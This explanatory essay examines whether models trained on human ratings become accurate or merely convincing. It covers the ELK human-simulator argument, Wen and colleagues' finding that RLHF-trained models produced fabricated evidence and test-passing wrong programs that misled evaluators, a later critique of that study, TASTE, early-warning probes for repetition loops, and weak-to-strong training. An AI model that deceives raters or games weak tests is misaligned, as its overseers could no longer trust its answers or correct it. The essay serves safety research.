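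Labelling mistakes give the human simulator a higher score than the translator. If people label 1,000 scenes and get ten wrong, the simulator, which predicts what people will say, matches all 1,000 labels, while the translator, which answers correctly, matches only 990. In the hypothetical hospital, the model that copied clinicians scored higher than the perfect detector for the same reason. A sepsis model that predicts which patients doctors will culture is also a human simulator.

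More cameras and more attentive labellers would help, but a system that searches through complicated plans may find one that fools them too. The Alignment Research Center, which published the 2021 paper, later considered rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. Its *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a simulator could use that state as a random seed to pick one of the situations consistent with the video. Its answers would then vary more without being a better guide to what had happened in the room.

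This thought experiment assumes that the predictor and the labellers both reason with tidy networks of probabilities. It shows that the labels cannot distinguish the two reporters, so good performance on them does not prove honesty. But Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious whether training would produce the simulator.

### More convincing, but no more correct

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF makes models better at persuading raters than at being right. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of its tests, 34 on average.

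The researchers used two reward models for the reading task, one trained on general preferences from the chatbot-rating site Chatbot Arena and the other on people's judgments about this type of question. They had too few human judgments for the programming task, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This was similar to how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

Evaluators then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which was which. The 35 evaluators for the reading task had three minutes per question, and the ten students who evaluated programs had ten minutes each.

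| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, percentage points | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 40.8%, 48.2% | 42.9%, 58.5% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong answers they accepted, before and after | 46.7%, 70.2% | 41.0%, 65.1% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. The students spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds, against 540 before), so lack of effort does not explain this. After training, the models' wrong answers contained more convincing fabricated evidence and more consistent arguments, and their wrong programs were harder to read but passed the tests that evaluators wrote. As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on the known answers. Those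 models became more accurate, and their errors misled people far less often.

A later re-examination makes the reading results much weaker evidence about ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the original code gave the reward model only the question, the two possible answers and the argument it was scoring. Without the passage, the reward model could not identify correct answers. The code also shortened the passage given to the language model. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened versions and judged that in about 86% to 88% of cases the shortened version was not enough to determine the answer. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

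Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, full passages, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer set-up but withheld the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the passages therefore accounts for most of the gain in accuracy. The newer model or the reasoning step may explain why the decline disappeared, so their claim that the missing text alone caused the decline is too strong.

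Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain the models for the other two settings. In the programming task, they found milder faults of the same kind. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and each program was limited to 384 tokens. Wen's team replied that limited information was part of the design, because human judges often have to work with it. Chandna and colleagues object that Wen's paper never mentioned this.

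The 2024 figures are no longer a good estimate of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people, but they do show that a trained model's arguments can deceive experienced readers. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead. Together, the two studies also show that the results depend heavily on whether the judge can see the passage. A reward model without the passage could only reward how an argument sounded, while training with the passage available made the answers more accurate.

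### Experts' preferences as the answer key

Wen's team could check their raters because every question had a known answer. Which research is worth doing has no known answer, so Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) used experts' preferences in place of known answers in *TASTE*. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

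Before discussion, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's 53% of the time. With chance agreement at 50%, this gives a kappa of 0.06, lower than the 0.23 for severe sepsis among the physicians Rhee and colleagues surveyed. Discussion did not raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion. Baig and colleagues measured this agreement across the two discussion pairs, so partners persuading each other could not have produced the increase.

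They then kept only confident preferences where the scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers agree with the label on these pairs 77% of the time. This estimate applies to clear-cut cases, like case E in the physicians' survey.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, and the others scored within the range expected from guessing. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If both figures come from the same runs, it matched only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, which the scoring guide had told researchers not to focus on. Removing the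 question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance, although Baig and colleagues count them among the leading models on general benchmarks for AI agents. Models can do far better on hard problems with verifiable answers. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 98% of 50 unpublished research-level physics problems at an average cost of under $3 each, according to an abstract that Tabarrok (2026) quotes in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*.

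TASTE cannot distinguish poor judgement from good judgement that differs from the experts', because its labels record the experts' preferences and not how the research turned out. If the experts preferred the weaker proposal in a fifth of the pairs, a perfect judge would score 80%, and a model that shared the experts' mistakes could score higher. A low score is therefore only weak evidence that a model would choose worse research.

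### Alarms before and after a failure

A developer can monitor a language model while it writes and stop it when something goes wrong, rather than wait for the finished answer to be judged. As with the ESM, an alarm may come before the failure or only once it is under way. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, citing the results of Kamran and colleagues for version 1 of the ESM.

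The study examined repetitive degeneration, in which a model gets stuck in a loop, repeating a phrase or pattern until it reaches its length limit. Three open models, Apertus, Llama and Mistral, each wrote ten answers of up to 4,096 tokens to each of 3,630 prompts. In the main test data, 3% to 9% of the answers ended in a loop. The main monitor was a linear probe, which computes a score at each token from a weighted sum of the network's internal activations at one layer. The researchers trained it to give high scores from 256 tokens before the loop onwards.

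The evaluation has three steps:

1. On validation data, set the lowest threshold at which no more than a chosen share of healthy answers, here 5%, raise an alarm.
2. Keep that threshold fixed and run the monitor on new answers.
3. Compare each alarm with the onset, the token at which the failure begins.

For comparison, De Negri and colleagues tested a rule that raises an alarm only when an answer reaches the length limit, several rules based on repetition or the model's confidence, and random alarms.

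| | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the length rule | 0.9990 | 0.9988 | 0.9995 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.9994 | 0.9986 | 0.9916 |
| Probe's first alarm came before onset | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| Same, best untrained rule | 30% | 36% | 20% |
| Same, random alarms | 25% | 34% | 17% |
| Probe's median first alarm | 172 tokens before onset | 137 before | 108 after |

The percentages cover only failing answers that triggered an alarm. Any alarm before the onset counts as early, so when the onset is late, even a useless monitor has many chances to raise an early alarm. The random alarms are therefore needed as a baseline. Compared with them, the probes gave some real warning on Apertus and Llama, but on Mistral they mostly detected loops that had already begun.

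The length rule had an almost perfect AUROC on all three models but never gave a warning. Every answer stuck in a loop runs to the length limit, so length identifies the failures only when it is too late to prevent them. AUROC was also a poor guide to which probe to use. De Negri and colleagues ranked 27 probes on the validation data, once by AUROC and once by the share of the 256 tokens before onset that each probe flagged. They then compared both rankings with the share each probe flagged on the test data. The rank correlation was 0.33 for AUROC and 0.94 for the share flagged.

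Warnings were less reliable on unfamiliar prompts. On prompts from two sources that the researchers had kept out of training, the Llama and Mistral probes gave their first alarm before onset in only 20% and 12% of cases.

These results depend on where the onset is placed, just as a sepsis model's lead time depends on time zero. De Negri and colleagues place it at the first token of the first loop, before a reader could know that the text will repeat. A later onset would make every alarm look earlier. Claude Sonnet 5 proposed the onsets, and human reviewers checked every test answer that had reached the limit. They confirmed 97% to 99% of the loops it had identified but moved the onset in 8% to 26% of those. In ten Apertus answers, Claude had placed the onset 380 to 1,250 tokens too late, so some detections would have been counted as warnings. Only one person reviewed each answer, so the study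 has no measure of how often two reviewers would choose the same token.

The start of a loop is still much easier to identify than the onset of sepsis. The reviewer can see the whole answer, and the loop's onset does not depend on whether anyone reacted to it, so there is no equivalent of the lactate order. De Negri and colleagues suggest using the same method for harmful content and invented facts, but have not yet tried it. Reviewers would then have to agree on when an answer became harmful or false, and their blind spots could again bias the onset labels.

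### How a model can outperform its teachers

A model trained on flawed human judgements can be more accurate than the people who made them. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinical psychologists who had read the personality-test results of 861 psychiatric patients and judged whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, he fitted a formula, a weighted sum of the test scores, to that person's judgements alone. The psychologists' judgements had an average correlation of 0.28 with the patients' recorded diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the formulas. Most of the formulas were more accurate than the psychologists whose judgements they were fitted to.

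The explanation is that people apply their own rules inconsistently. Suppose a judgement J is the sum of a consistent rule R and random noise that has nothing to do with the patient. If T is the truth, then

corr(J, T) = corr(R, T) × (standard deviation of R / standard deviation of J)

Noise makes J vary more than R, so the fraction is below 1 and the judgement is less accurate than the rule behind it. If the rule has a correlation of 0.50 with the truth and the fraction is 0.7, the judge's correlation with the truth is 0.35. A formula that recovers the rule has a correlation of 0.50, even though it was fitted without any true answers.

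Robyn Dawes, another psychologist, later compared Goldberg's formulas with some alternatives. Formulas with random weights, each with the right sign, reached 0.30 on the same data, and one with equal weights reached 0.34. A formula fitted to the diagnoses themselves reached 0.46. Removing the psychologists' inconsistency had gained 0.03, and correcting the faulty weights they gave to the test scores, which Goldberg's formulas had copied, gained another 0.15.

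Large language models have a further advantage over Goldberg's formulas, because they have already learned a great deal before anyone gives them labels. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained a strong model on labels from a much weaker one and measured how much of the gap between them it recovered:

gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (strong model trained on true answers − weak teacher)

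If the teacher scores 60% and the student scores 80%, but the student would have scored 90% if trained on true answers, it has recovered two-thirds of the gap. With a GPT-2-level teacher and GPT-4 as the student, Burns and colleagues recovered nearly 80% of the gap on language tasks, using an extra training term that reinforced the student's own confident answers. The labels apparently helped the student apply what it had already learned instead of teaching it the task from scratch. Results were much poorer on predicting human preferences between chatbot answers, which is the task a reward model performs. Ordinary training usually recovered only about 10% of the gap there.

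Anthropic returned to the problem in *Automated Alignment Researchers*, an April 2026 report reposted by Fred Talks (2026). Two of the company's researchers recovered 23% of the gap in seven days, according to Intelligibberish (2026). Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% in five days, for $18,000. The result is strong evidence that weak labels can be enough on some problems. However, calculating the percentage requires the true answers, so a team that uses it to choose a method is also using those answers. Developers could not calculate this score for a task where people cannot tell who is right.

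Developers can sometimes train a model without using human approval as the target. For example, a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language such as Lean, so persuasive writing cannot make an invalid step pass. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

The quality of an automatic check depends on what it covers. Wen's team rewarded programs for passing two easy tests, with no human approval during training, and the models learned to write incorrect programs that passed simple tests. Correctness improved when the team rewarded programs for passing the full set of tests.

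### Random errors and shared errors

Whether a model improves on its human teachers or repeats their mistakes depends mainly on whether the teachers' errors are random or systematic. Suppose nine people judge each answer. If each has an independent 70% chance of being right, the majority is right 90% of the time. If all nine instead overlook the same 30% of faulty answers, the majority overlooks them too, and adding more people who make the same mistake would not help.

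Training on many ratings works somewhat like a vote, because the model learns from different people's verdicts on similar answers. Random errors cancel out, as they did in the sepsis calculation, where they left the ranking of patients intact. But when raters' errors depend on something visible in the answer, such as a confident tone, the model can learn those errors, and a better model will learn them more exactly. Weak models are an imperfect substitute for human teachers in this respect. Burns and colleagues warned that human errors may be easier for a strong model to imitate than a weak model's errors, since the strong model has read so much human writing.

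RLHF can also make rare rating errors common, because it changes the answers being rated, whereas Goldberg's formulas could not change the patients. Suppose raters never notice invented quotations, and 1% of a model's answers contain one. This oversight hardly affects the reward model's measured accuracy. But if invented quotations win approval, training will make them more common, and the oversight may soon affect half the answers.

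A developer can test whether raters' errors are random or shared by using a sample of answers that experts have checked thoroughly. If the majority verdict of nine raters is much closer to the experts' findings than a single rater's verdict, the errors are largely random and more ratings will help. If the nine agree with each other but not with the experts, more ratings will only reinforce the shared mistake in the model, and raters need better information or more time. After training, the developer has to repeat the test on the new model's answers, because training has selected them for approval.
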